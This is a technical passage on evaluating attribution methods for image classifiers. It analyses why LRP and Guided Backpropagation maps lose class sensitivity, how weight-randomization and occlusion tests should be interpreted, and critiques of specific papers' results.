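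*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps as the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than as a score for each input. This could explain why these methods have helped detect spurious correlations. But such a map is not an attribution map in the usual sense, and it is not evidence for one class over another.

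### How positive relevance loses the class

Sixt and colleagues also examined the z⁺-rule, which divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation all use it. For a network with n layers, the map is

Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ ⋯ Zₙ⁺ v,

where v contains the explained logit and every matrix has only non-negative entries. Their theorem says that a product of ever more such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ. Multiplying it by v gives c(γᵀv). Since γᵀv is a single number, the top of the network can change only the scale and the sign of the map, and its pattern is always c.

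This happens because the columns of the first matrix span a cone, and each further matrix replaces them with non-negative mixtures of themselves, which stay inside the cone and move closer together. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Sixt and colleagues say that dense layers meet these conditions.

A made-up example shows how fast this process is. Suppose each layer has two units, and passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The table gives each unit's share of the relevance.

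| Layers passed | All relevance starts on unit 1 | All relevance starts on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 61% and 39% | 52% and 48% |
| 5 | 57.2% and 42.8% | 57.0% and 43.0% |

The difference between the two starting points shrinks by a factor of 0.3 per layer and is almost gone after five layers. Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows (1.5, −0.8) and (−0.5, 1.8) also preserves the total relevance, but it multiplies the difference by 2.3 per layer. Rules that keep negative relevance can therefore stay sensitive to the class, though they may also amplify small differences into noise.

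The matrices nearest the input come first in the product, so the pattern c depends mainly on the lower layers and the image. A converged map therefore reflects φ and would look like lower-layer signal when layers are randomized from the top down, so its resemblance to φ can't rule out that the method ignores the top layers.

To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back through the network, and computed the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. They used 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Nearly all the modified backpropagation methods they tested reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For LRP-α1β0, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer network.

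Two tests on complete maps divided the methods in the same way. In the first, the maps for the true class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In the second, VGG-16's layers were randomized from the top down, and the converging methods' SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were random.

Randomizing the last layer sometimes made γᵀv negative, which reversed the sign of the entire map. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each randomized map with both the original map and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM. One should also check signed rank correlations image by image, because values of +1 and −1 can average to 0, making a method that can only flip its map look fully sensitive.

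### Which LRP rules escape

The convergence result does not condemn every LRP rule.

- LRP-0 keeps negative contributions and equals Gradient × Input in a ReLU network without biases. It did not converge.
- LRP-αβ weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. It converged for the common setting α = 2, β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.
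- DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the input with a reference, did not converge. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that exchange, it converged too.

Many users combine rules, with LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomization changed the maps from this combination, but mainly in the brightness of broad regions. The detail inside each region stayed the same because the convolutional rules determined it. The combination did not help on ResNet-50. Global average pooling sends the same signal to all 49 positions in the last convolutional layer's 7 × 7 grid, and a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix signals across a grid that small.

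This matters for the VGG-16 maps of the fish and the golf ball, for which Binder and colleagues used LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional ones. LRP-γ favours positive contributions but keeps the negative ones, and Sixt and colleagues did not test it. Some of the structure that survived randomization could come from convergence rather than from a limit on faithful maps. Binder and colleagues cite the convergence paper as arguing that methods that fail the test should be discarded, but they do not discuss its theorem. Five of the six researchers who wrote the Binder paper also wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP.

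Simple fixes at the top of the network don't remove the cause. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class, which magnifies a tiny difference between two nearly identical maps. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation uses negative weights only in the last dense layer. This increases class sensitivity, but Sixt and colleagues expect a few more dense layers with the z⁺-rule to remove that gain.

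### Explaining a different class on the trained network

One can test directly whether a method uses the top layers by explaining a different class with the same network. If the last layer is linear, this replaces one class's weight vector with another's, whereas the first step of a cascade replaces it with random numbers. Both classes' weights are trained, so this test avoids an objection that Binder and colleagues raise against randomization, which is that it tests a model nobody would use.

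The lower-layer argument also applies when comparing maps for different classes. If φ does not respond to a pixel, that pixel has no effect on any class score, so the lake should be dark in the maps for both "tench" and "golf ball". Two unrelated classes can also have similar unsigned maps because φ responds unevenly to the image. Some similarity between classes therefore does not indicate a defect.

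A faithful method cannot give the same map to two classes that rely on different parts of the image. Sixt and colleagues used LRP-α1β0 to explain VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" logits for a photograph of a cat and a dog. After they scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, the sum of absolute differences was 0.000371. Intact lower layers can't account for this similarity if the two logits depend on different animals, because φ passes on features of both animals and the layers above determine which features affect each logit.

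One can check whether the model's cat and dog logits depend on different regions by covering each animal in turn and recording how both logits change. If covering each animal lowers its own logit more than the other, nearly identical maps for the two logits show that the method has lost information from the top layers. If both logits respond to the same regions, as they might for two breeds of spaniel, identical maps are correct and the test can't show whether the method ignores the top layers.

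Nie and colleagues ran a larger version without such a check. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between their maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. The random network's classes mean nothing, yet the gradient's maps still differed between them. A large distance therefore shows that a method responds to the choice of logit, but it may come from noise and does not show that the map highlights the right evidence.

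They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same. This is only one picture, and altering it also changes the activations inside φ. Explaining two classes for the same unaltered image is a cleaner comparison because it keeps those activations fixed.

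### Full randomization and edges from untrained filters

Randomizing the lower layers φ as well leaves no trained layers, so only the image, the architecture and the attribution formula can keep the maps similar. A large drop in the similarity score at this last stage, as with the SmoothGrad maps of apple leaves, suggests that the trained lower layers accounted for much of the earlier similarity. If the score hardly changes, they accounted for almost none of it.

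However, a method that ignores the top layers g can still show a large drop in similarity once every layer is randomized. Guided Backpropagation, for example, gives different maps on a trained and a random VGG-16 because the trained filters remove background. Full randomization can reveal that a map depends only on the image, but not that it depends on the lower layers φ and ignores g.

It may seem odd that a network with no training can produce a recognizable outline at all. Adebayo and colleagues explain it with a network that has one 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the activations. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

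Σₖ Σₗ a₍ᵢ₊ₖ, ⱼ₊ₗ₎ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. The pixel's brightness enters only through this pattern of neighbouring units. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge some are on and others off, and the gradient differs.

A one-dimensional case can be worked out by hand. Let a row of pixels have the values 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, and let the filter weights be 2, −3 and 0.5. In flat areas, the filter's output is −0.5 times the brightness, which is negative, so those units are off. Only the unit centred on the last dark pixel is on, with an output of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. The gradient map is therefore

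0, 2, −3, 0.5, 0, 0.

Reversing the signs of all three weights makes the flat areas active and gives them a gradient of 0.5, except at the ends of the row. The three pixels around the edge now have gradients of 2.5, −2.5 and 1, so the edge stands out again, even though the filter is untrained in both cases.

This differs from the finding of Nie and colleagues that plain gradients in a random convolutional network are noise, because the two networks combine activations differently above the filters. The network of Adebayo and colleagues adds up all activations with a weight of 1, whereas that of Nie and colleagues gives each one its own random weight, positive or negative, which scrambles the pattern. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative signals to zero, so what remains has a positive average and acts much like a plain sum. Such a sum shows edges with one filter and approaches the image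 patch itself with many random filters.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers, but they do not prove it. They also ran an edge detector, which uses no model, on the images they gave to Inception v3. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the detector's output, as measured by SSIM. The match is not exact. Nie and colleagues compared Guided Backpropagation with a detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour, and found that Guided Backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 left out some background that the detector highlighted.

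An edge detector is also an easy-to-run baseline for cascading randomization. If its output resembles the trained network's map as closely as the partly randomized network's map does, the similarity that survives randomization is not evidence that the trained lower layers contributed anything.

### Comparing the map with φ's own

A third comparison uses the map that Binder and colleagues made by summing φ's activations and explaining the sum. If the structure that survives randomization comes from φ, it should resemble this map. A poor match would count against the lower-layer explanation, though a different combination of φ's features might match better than their sum.

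A good match is harder to interpret, because a method that ignores the top layers would also produce one. According to Nie and colleagues' analysis, a Guided Backpropagation map on VGG-16 is close to the output of the convolutional layers alone, whatever the class. The useful evidence is therefore in how the trained network's map differs from φ's map. A faithful map should give more weight to the features that g uses and less to those it ignores, and these differences should change with the class. A map that matches φ's almost perfectly for every class adds no information about g.

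Summing the activations can mislead, because the same operation made edges visible in the one-filter network. Even an untrained φ can give a map with clear outlines, so the comparison also needs the same map from a copy of φ with random weights. A match with the trained φ suggests something learned only if it is closer than the match with the random copy.

The three comparisons work best together, as the table shows.

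| Two classes with different evidence | Similarity once all layers are random | φ's own map | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps differ in the right places | Much lower than with only the top random | Partial match, better than with an untrained φ | Trained lower layers limit how far a faithful map can change |
| Maps nearly identical | Much lower than with only the top random | Near-perfect match for every class | The method reflects φ and ignores g |
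| Maps nearly identical | About as high as before | Trained and untrained φ match equally well | The map mostly follows the image |

Results can be mixed. On VGG-16, for example, the map from the LRP combination changed in its broad layout but kept its fine detail. The broad layout of such a map may carry information about the class even though the fine detail does not.

These comparisons have to use the network and data in question, because results don't transfer reliably. According to Binder and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some methods appear to fail because of the chosen task, not because they are insensitive to the weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change. If every image shows a single object on a blank background, for instance, a faithful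 map may have nothing else to highlight.

### What occlusion tests can settle

The best evidence for Guided Backpropagation and LRP is the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues. In it, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants beat the gradient-based methods that do better under randomization. The main run used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with maps for the true class. Binder and colleagues ranked square regions by their average score in the map and blurred the top 30. The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so the 30 together covered at most about 4 or 13 percent of the usual 224 × 224 pixel image. The paper plots the results as curves without summary figures, but the gap is visible on all three networks tested.

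The occlusion result shows that these maps find regions that matter to the trained network. But most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and covering it lowers the probability of the true class whether or not the map depended on that class. A Guided Backpropagation map for "golf ball" on the photograph of the fish would probably highlight the fish too, and would do just as well in the test if one tracked the score for "tench". Sixt and colleagues likewise explain that so few people had noticed the problem because the standard data sets have only one class of object per image.

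One of the LRP rules in the occlusion test may have this problem. It is a form of LRP-αβ that sets β separately for each neuron, up to a maximum of 3. Sixt and colleagues found convergence at β = 1 and, on ResNet-50, still considerable convergence at β = 4, so this rule may well converge on ResNet-50 too, though neither paper measured it. If it does, a method can beat the gradient at occlusion while giving nearly the same map for every class.

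Testing on photographs with several objects could separate the two abilities. Binder and colleagues repeated the test on MSCOCO and on 5,000 images from PASCAL VOC, another collection of everyday scenes. But on MSCOCO they explained only the label with the highest prediction, so the test did not compare two classes in one image.

A small change would supply that comparison. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one can measure how far the cat logit falls when the highest-scoring regions of the cat map are covered, then restore the image and repeat the measurement with the dog map. If a method gives both classes the same map, the same regions are covered both times, so the two falls are equal even if the method finds animals well. A method that explains the class should produce a clearly larger fall for the cat map.

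The results also depend on the form of the test. Averaging scores over a region favours smooth maps, and if the scores keep their signs, the noise in a gradient map partly cancels, leaving the ranking of regions close to random. Guided Backpropagation's advantage did not appear in ROAR, a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and then retrains the network. Sixt and colleagues note that Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did equally badly on ROAR, both worse than a random baseline.

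Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect because it creates partly implausible images. They argue that it at least tests the trained model, while randomization creates a largely implausible model. Comparing the trained network's attribution maps for two classes avoids both problems because it changes neither the image nor the weights.

Whether class insensitivity matters depends on what the map is used for. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features predict the disease and the image contains no competing evidence. A map of what φ responds to may be enough for these scans. But it isn't enough to explain why a network classified an image as "tench" rather than "golf ball", because the layers that determine the class have hardly any influence on the map.

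## Setting the expected change at each stage and judging a result

Comparing maps for two classes can reveal that a method ignores the top layers, but not how similar a faithful method's maps should remain to the originals once those layers are random. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) summarize the original test as a rule that methods are more faithful if similarity falls faster. Under that rule, the ideal similarity curve would drop to zero at the first stage. They propose two revised tests but no other curve to compare a result with. A single curve is unlikely to fit every case, because the expected similarity depends on the network, the images and the form of the map. Theory determines part of the curve's shape, and the rest can be measured.

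### The expected shape

The expected curve is simpler for signed maps. Every stage of a cascade randomizes the final linear layer, so the earlier argument about reversing the signs of that layer's weights applies throughout. The expected signed correlation for the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients is therefore zero from the first stage onward, however many lower layers are still trained. If the signed correlation for one of these methods falls gradually over many stages, the reset may have missed the final layer.

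The correlation from a single draw still varies around zero, and φ affects how much. If a map effectively contains d independent regions, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.14 for 49 regions and 0.32 for ten. A signed correlation of 0.3 from one draw may therefore be due to chance. The zero average does not apply to LRP rules that treat positive and negative weights differently, to maps without negative scores, or to tests that leave the classifier trained.

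Unsigned maps keep much more, and the earlier formula for one random linear layer above φ extends to different ways of removing the signs. Up to a constant, the size of each pixel's score is sᵢuᵢ, where sᵢ is the norm of φ's response, as before, and uᵢ is a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of v. If the factors are independent and c again measures how unevenly φ responds, the maps from two draws have a correlation of

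c² / (c² + v(1 + c²)).

The way a method turns signed values into a map determines v. Taking absolute values gives v = π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. Averaging absolute gradients over three colour channels divides that value by three if the channels vary independently. Setting negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, gives v = π − 1, or about 2.14, because a random half of the scores become zero.

| c | Absolute values, one channel | Absolute values averaged over three channels | Negative scores set to zero |
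|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

Three maps that respond equally well to the new weights can therefore have expected correlations of 0.47, 0.72 and 0.19. The colour channels of a pixel usually have related gradients, so a map that averages them should have an expected correlation between the values in the first two columns. The cells of a Grad-CAM map are not independent either, because they share one set of channel weights. The order of the columns is more reliable than the numbers. The numbers are also Pearson correlations, not rank correlations.

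As the cascade moves down, φ gets smaller and the random layers above it mix signals from neighbouring positions, so unsigned similarity should generally fall towards the floor. It falls most at the stages that randomize the blocks responsible for φ's uneven response. It can also rise from one stage to the next, because removing a trained block may bring φ's pattern of responses closer to the trained map.

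| Stage | Signed maps | Unsigned maps |
|---|---|---|
| Top layers random | Zero on average, with scatter between draws | Often well above the floor, depending on φ and on how the method forms its map |
| Middle layers random too | Zero on average | Moving towards the floor, possibly in sudden steps |
| Whole network random | Zero on average | At the floor |

Neither the number of randomized layers nor their share of the weights predicts the score. The three fully connected layers of VGG16 hold about 89 percent of its weights, but randomizing them leaves every convolutional layer unchanged, so the features keep their entire spatial layout.

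### Building a reference for each stage

For unsigned maps, theory gives only a rough outline of the expected change at each stage, so the actual values have to come from the network under test. The following procedure produces them.

1. Fix the images, the baseline, the scaling of the maps and the explained class. Note which variables each stage resets (weights, biases, batch normalization) and the distribution of the new values.
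2. At each stage, draw several random versions of g and record how much the output changes for each.
3. Compute the method's map for every draw. Compare these maps with the trained network's map, which gives the method's curve, and with one another, which gives the similarity between random draws.
4. Divide the image into a grid. Cover each cell in turn, for the trained network and for every randomized one, and record the change in the explained logit. The similarity between the two sets of changes gives a reference curve that does not depend on the method.
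5. Average the method's map over the same cells and compare the two curves stage by stage, signed with signed and unsigned with unsigned.

Explaining the same class before and after randomization matters. If the randomized network chooses the class again, its map may become more similar to the trained network's map for a reason unrelated to the method's quality. The highest of 38 random logits is typically about two standard deviations above the average, so the weights behind it happen to agree with the image's features. If the network averages its last feature map over all positions, the Grad-CAM map for that class is then mostly positive and resembles the total activation.

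Measuring the similarity between random draws takes little compute, but it cannot replace the occlusion curve. Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every version of g, so its maps from different random draws would agree with one another as closely as they agree with the trained map. The comparison would therefore fail to flag a method that ignores the top layers. Occlusion avoids this problem because it measures the model directly.

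For 40 images, six stages and five draws, a 14 × 14 grid requires about 244,000 forward passes, which is manageable for a small network. However, occlusion misses evidence that occurs twice. If either of two leaf spots is enough for a diagnosis, covering one barely changes the logit, so both look unimportant. Shapley values avoid this by averaging the effect of each cell over many combinations of covered and uncovered cells. Estimating them for a coarser 7 × 7 grid from 100 random orders takes about six million passes, so they may be practical only for a few stages.

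Estimates from random orders also contain sampling noise, which lowers the reference curve. A standard correction is to estimate each model's values twice, correlate the two estimates to measure their repeatability, and divide the observed correlation between models by the geometric mean of the two repeatabilities. For example, if repeatability is 0.8 for both models, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.48, and dividing by 0.8 recovers the true value.

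The number of draws often limits precision more than the number of images does. If all images share one random network, an unusual draw affects every score, and adding images does not correct for it. Drawing a new network for each image takes almost no extra computation and averages over draws as well as images. With a shared network and a standard deviation of 0.1 between draws, five draws leave a standard error of about 0.045, which is too large to distinguish a score of 0.75 from 0.81.

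A faithful method's unsigned curve should stay close to the occlusion curve, even if both are at 0.7. If the method's curve lies clearly above, its map changes less than the model does, and the class comparison can show whether the method ignores g. If the curve lies clearly below, the map may be noisy, and small changes to the image will show whether it is. Matching curves are necessary for faithfulness but do not prove it, because the method's map can change by the same amount as the occlusion map and still highlight the wrong cells. Checking the cell-by-cell agreement between the two maps on the trained network, which the procedure already computes, guards against this.

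### The apple-leaf result

*FedXCrop* is a good case to try this on because it reports every stage. Its classifier is MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network that sorts leaf photographs into 38 classes with about 99.4 percent accuracy. The 40 images in the cascade all belong to four apple classes. The weight shares in the table come from the architecture, not the paper.

| Randomized so far | Weights that are random | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
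|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 2% | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and block 18 | 20% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and blocks 14–17 | 76% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and blocks 10–13 | 92% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| and blocks 6–9 | 98% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| and blocks 0–5 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Randomizing blocks 14–17 lowers SmoothGrad's similarity from 0.81 to 0.32, although blocks 0–13, with all the early filters for edges and texture, keep their trained weights. If low-level image structure caused SmoothGrad's partial failure, as the paper concludes, similarity should have stayed high while the image and the lowest layers were unchanged. The similarity before this drop therefore seems to have depended mainly on trained blocks high in the network.

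The lower-layer explanation fits the sequence better. The first stage leaves all the trained features intact. Block 18 is a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes channels but not positions, so randomizing it preserves the layout of the features below. Blocks 14–17 contain 3 × 3 filters that do mix positions, on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, and they hold more than half of the network's weights. A large drop when they are randomized is unsurprising. The paper is right that SmoothGrad's layout depends little on the final layer, but a faithful unsigned map could behave the same way.

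Alternatively, the drop may be partly due to which random weights were drawn. MobileNetV2's activation function is flat below 0 and above 6. If the random blocks pushed many activations into those ranges, most gradients would vanish and the ranking of pixels would become arbitrary. The paper reports neither the change in output nor results from repeated draws of the weights, so we can't tell whether this happened. Without repeated draws, we also can't tell whether the rise from 0.75 to 0.81 is real.

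Grad-CAM should start lower than SmoothGrad even if both respond correctly to the new classifier, so its lower starting point does not make it the more faithful method. The table of expected correlations also suggests this difference. SmoothGrad in this study takes absolute values and averages them over the colour channels, which removes all signs, while Grad-CAM keeps some sign information. Random classifier weights are as likely as the same weights with every sign flipped, and the positive parts of the two resulting maps add up to the absolute map. On average, the positive part therefore has half the absolute map's covariance with the trained map.

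The photographs add some similarity of their own. On average, the leaf covers about 60 percent of the image in the paper's larger sample, and the background is uniform. Let A be the probability that a random leaf pixel outranks a random background pixel, and suppose that A is the same in both maps and that they agree on nothing else. Their rank correlation is then

12 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (A − ½)²,

which is 0.72 for A = 1, 0.26 for A = 0.8 and 0.12 for A = 0.7. Telling leaf from background fairly well would be enough to produce SmoothGrad's final score of 0.26. It would not be enough for 0.81, even if the separation were perfect, so those maps must also agree on detail inside the leaf or the background.

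Several measurements would decide between the two readings:

- **Correlation inside the leaf only.** The data set includes copies of the photographs with the background removed, from which *FedXCrop* already derives leaf outlines. If the early scores fall to near zero inside the outlines, they reflected little more than the leaf's position.
- **Occlusion at the first two stages.** If the occlusion curve is also near 0.75, SmoothGrad changed as much as the model did. If it is near 0.3, SmoothGrad changed too little and the paper's criticism is largely correct.
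- **Blocks 17, 16, 15 and 14 one at a time, with several draws each.** This would show whether the drop is gradual and whether it repeats.
- **A SmoothGrad map for a second disease.** This test is weaker here, because each photograph shows a single leaf and both logits may respond to the same spots.

For the centrally trained model, SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62 percent of images, compared with 32 percent for Grad-CAM and about 16 percent by chance. These figures rely on disease outlines that the researchers estimated from colour. *FedXCrop* discounts SmoothGrad's advantage because of the cascade, reasoning that a method driven by the image would also respond to spots of strong contrast. It therefore advises against showing SmoothGrad maps to practitioners as evidence of what the model learned. However, if the high scores early in the cascade come from trained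 features, the cascade is not a good reason to discount SmoothGrad's better result.

### Changing the maps under comparison

Researchers have also proposed changing the test so that intact layers matter less. Binder and colleagues, for example, propose counting only features to which φ responds. Reporting the score for several response thresholds would at least show how much the choice of threshold affects the score.

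For gradient maps, dividing each pixel's absolute score by sᵢ avoids the threshold. With a random linear layer above φ, the division leaves only the random factor uᵢ, so the expected correlation with the trained map falls to about zero. If the maps are still similar after the division, something other than φ's uneven response must explain it. The norms sᵢ have to come from φ's plain gradients, because norms estimated from a defective method's maps would cancel the defect too. The division also magnifies errors at pixels where sᵢ is small, so sᵢ still needs a lower limit.

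Leaving out the skip path is useful when a test re-randomizes the weights of one residual block under a trained classifier. LRP can separate out the constant part of the map, as in the ResNet-34 experiment, and for gradients one can block the backward signal along the skip connection. The remaining map shows how the method responds to the new weights, but the test no longer assesses the map a user would see. Separating the paths also becomes unwieldy beyond a few blocks, because 16 such blocks create 65,536 routes through the network.

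### Randomizing from the bottom up

Bottom-up randomization destroys φ first, so trained lower features cannot keep the maps similar. Hedström and colleagues compared top-down and bottom-up randomization on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using SSIM on maps scaled by their root mean square. In both orders, ImageNet accuracy fell to about 0.1 percent, the level of guessing, once one layer was random. But SSIM dropped faster in the bottom-up order for every method, and the methods differed less from one another. Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule seemed almost unaffected in the top-down order but changed clearly in the bottom-up order.

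Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because two altered models can be equally accurate while their maps differ greatly in similarity to the original model's. A random classifier on intact features and a trained classifier on meaningless features both perform at chance, but only with the intact features do the model's responses still follow the layout learned in training.

According to the paper's supplement, the ranking of the methods hardly changed with the order of randomization, though the main text describes the order as influencing the ranking. This small effect fits poorly with the lower-layer explanation, because if intact lower layers were the main reason some methods rank below others, randomizing those layers first should have rearranged the ranking. Hedström and colleagues suggest that SSIM's sensitivity to noise may have hidden the order's effect.

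One experiment tested why the order of randomization matters by randomizing only the first or only the last layer and measuring how much LRP-ε scores changed. Randomizing the first layer changed the explanations of both an intermediate layer and the output, while randomizing the last layer changed only the explanation of the output, and by less. The last layer could not have affected the intermediate layer's explanation, because that explanation does not involve the layers above it. The result for the output, however, is evidence that randomizing the bottom of the network changes the map more than randomizing the top.

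A bottom-up cascade can change attribution maps more than a top-down one without being a better test. It randomizes the layers that Guided Backpropagation depends on, so the method looks sensitive even though it still ignores the class. Bottom-up order therefore rules out intact lower layers as the reason maps stay similar, but it also removes the chance of detecting a method that ignores the top layers. A bottom-up cascade can supplement a top-down one with a reference curve, but it tests something different. Hedström and colleagues themselves call for more experiments before others adopt bottom-up order.

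### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

The two revised tests are named after the model parameter randomization test (MPRT), a common name for the test of Adebayo and colleagues. Smooth MPRT is designed to keep noisy methods from gaining an advantage. It adds random noise to the image N times, averages the N maps from each model, and compares the two averages. The score stabilized at about N = 50, so the test takes roughly fifty times as much computation as the original.

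In a bottom-up cascade on 1,000 ImageNet images, averaging out the noise raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods considerably but hardly affected methods such as Guided Backpropagation. Noise therefore accounts for part of the gradient's good results, but apparently only a small part. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Because this gap remained with φ randomized first and the noise averaged out, neither intact lower layers nor noise explains most of it in these experiments. Differences in how sparse or smooth the maps are could explain some of the rest, because SSIM responds to both.

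Averaging takes more computing time. It also means that the test partly assesses a different map from the one the user gets, because the average gradient over noisy copies of the input is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be a real property of a method, and that the test blurs the distinction between the gradient and SmoothGrad.

Efficient MPRT drops both the stages and the similarity score. It randomizes the whole network at once and calculates

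(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the trained network's map, ê is the random network's map and ξ measures complexity. To obtain ξ, one sorts the scores into 100 bins by value and computes the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, from the share pₖ of pixels in each bin. The reasoning is that a random network has a less certain output, so a faithful map should become more disordered. The test needs only two maps per image.

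The test's main weakness is that a histogram contains no positions. If the trained network's map highlights the fish and the random network's map highlights an equally large patch of the lake with the same attribution values, the histograms are identical and the test detects no change. Dividing by ξ(e), the trained map's entropy, also favours methods whose trained maps are sparse. Suppose 90 percent of a map's pixels fall into one bin and the rest spread evenly over ten others, giving an entropy of about 0.56. If randomization turns the map into normally distributed noise with an entropy of about 3.9, the score is roughly 6. A dense map that starts at 3.5 and ends as the same noise scores only about 0.1.

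None of the ten methods produced maps as complex as random numbers, and none was best on every data set and network. Hedström and colleagues take this as a sign that all the methods perform poorly in absolute terms. That inference is doubtful, because the image and the architecture still shape a faithful map of a random network, so the map need not look like pure noise. When random numbers were used as an attribution method, they ranked lower than under the original test, but LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each scored below them in some settings.

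Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each gave stable results after slight disturbances to the image or the weights and different results after severe ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of data, network and methods, Efficient MPRT scored highest nine times and Smooth MPRT seven times, while the original MPRT never did. But all the scores lay between about 0.52 and 0.74, and many differences were smaller than their standard deviations. A test can also be stable without measuring faithfulness. Efficient MPRT can't be used to set the expected change when only the top layers are random, because it has no stage where only those layers are randomized.

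### A yes-or-no result

Binder and colleagues hold that randomization supports a yes-or-no finding, not a ranking, and the results of Hedström and colleagues fit that view. The output of every method Hedström and colleagues tried, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomization, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

Passing the randomization test shows little unless the result specifies the stage at which the map changed. A map that changes only after the lower layers are randomized depends on some weights, but perhaps not on those that choose the class. A simple test for the first stage is whether randomizing the classifier changes the map more than an imperceptible change to the image does on the trained network. Several random draws of the classifier are enough for this test. The occlusion curve is still needed to judge whether the change was large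 enough and in the right places.

Recent papers use the test quite differently. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, expect the persistence that *FedXCrop* counts as a partial failure. They ran a cascade on VGG16 with a photograph of a sea lion and found that the object's structure disappeared first, then the edges, leaving noise. They attribute this order to the layers responsible for edges staying intact until late in the cascade. They treat the gradual loss as evidence that their method depends on learned weights at several depths.

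This expectation fits the lower-layer account, but the evidence is one image without similarity scores. Edges can also remain in a map after objects disappear even if no layer is trained, because untrained filters respond to edges too. The final map here is noise, which counts against that explanation. The method also complicates the result. It searches for the pixels that best preserve the explained logit, and it blocks updates that would switch on units that were inactive for the original image. By design, the map therefore depends on the lower layers' pattern of active units, whatever g computes. Running the cascade without this restriction would show how much of the surviving edge structure comes from it.

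Zhang and McMillan rely mainly on an intervention that leaves the weights unchanged. They switch off the channels that support the trained network's prediction and measure how well the highlighted pixels can still restore the class. On VGG16, their method without the filter kept 79 percent of its score, compared with 36 to 42 percent for the main comparison methods. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect. Most cascades lack this kind of control, which shows what an equally large but irrelevant change to the model would do.

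*Hidden Monotonicity* calls the cascade a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues. Its main evaluation measures localization, robustness and the effect of removing pixels. But it also uses the cascade to rank methods, presenting the low similarity of its SplitCAM and SplitGrad maps as proof that they depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights. Without a reference curve, a lower score is not clearly better at a stage where 13 convolutional layers still have their trained weights. Noise might contribute to the low similarity. This would have to be checked for each setting, because two SplitCAM settings on VGG16 scored 0.39 and 1.01 on the paper's measure of how strongly maps react to small changes in the image.

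The way SplitLRP propagates relevance explains its rank correlation of about 1.00 more specifically than the intact lower layers do. The method rewrites the network as the difference of two networks with only non-negative weights and passes relevance back through them. If the activations are also non-negative, this amounts to a long product of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues proved that a map loses the influence of the top layers in this situation. Using a signed correlation does not avoid this problem, because all the scores are then positive.

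The paper's explanation is instead exploding gradients in the split network. But it also notes that LRP rescales relevance at every layer to keep the total the same, which makes size alone an unlikely cause. Convergence would also explain why SplitLRP changed most when the researchers read the map at layer 26, close to the top of the convolutional part, where relevance has passed through few matrices. The paper does not test this explanation, but comparing SplitLRP maps for two classes with different evidence would. If convergence is the cause, the maps should be almost identical near the input and differ more at layer 26.
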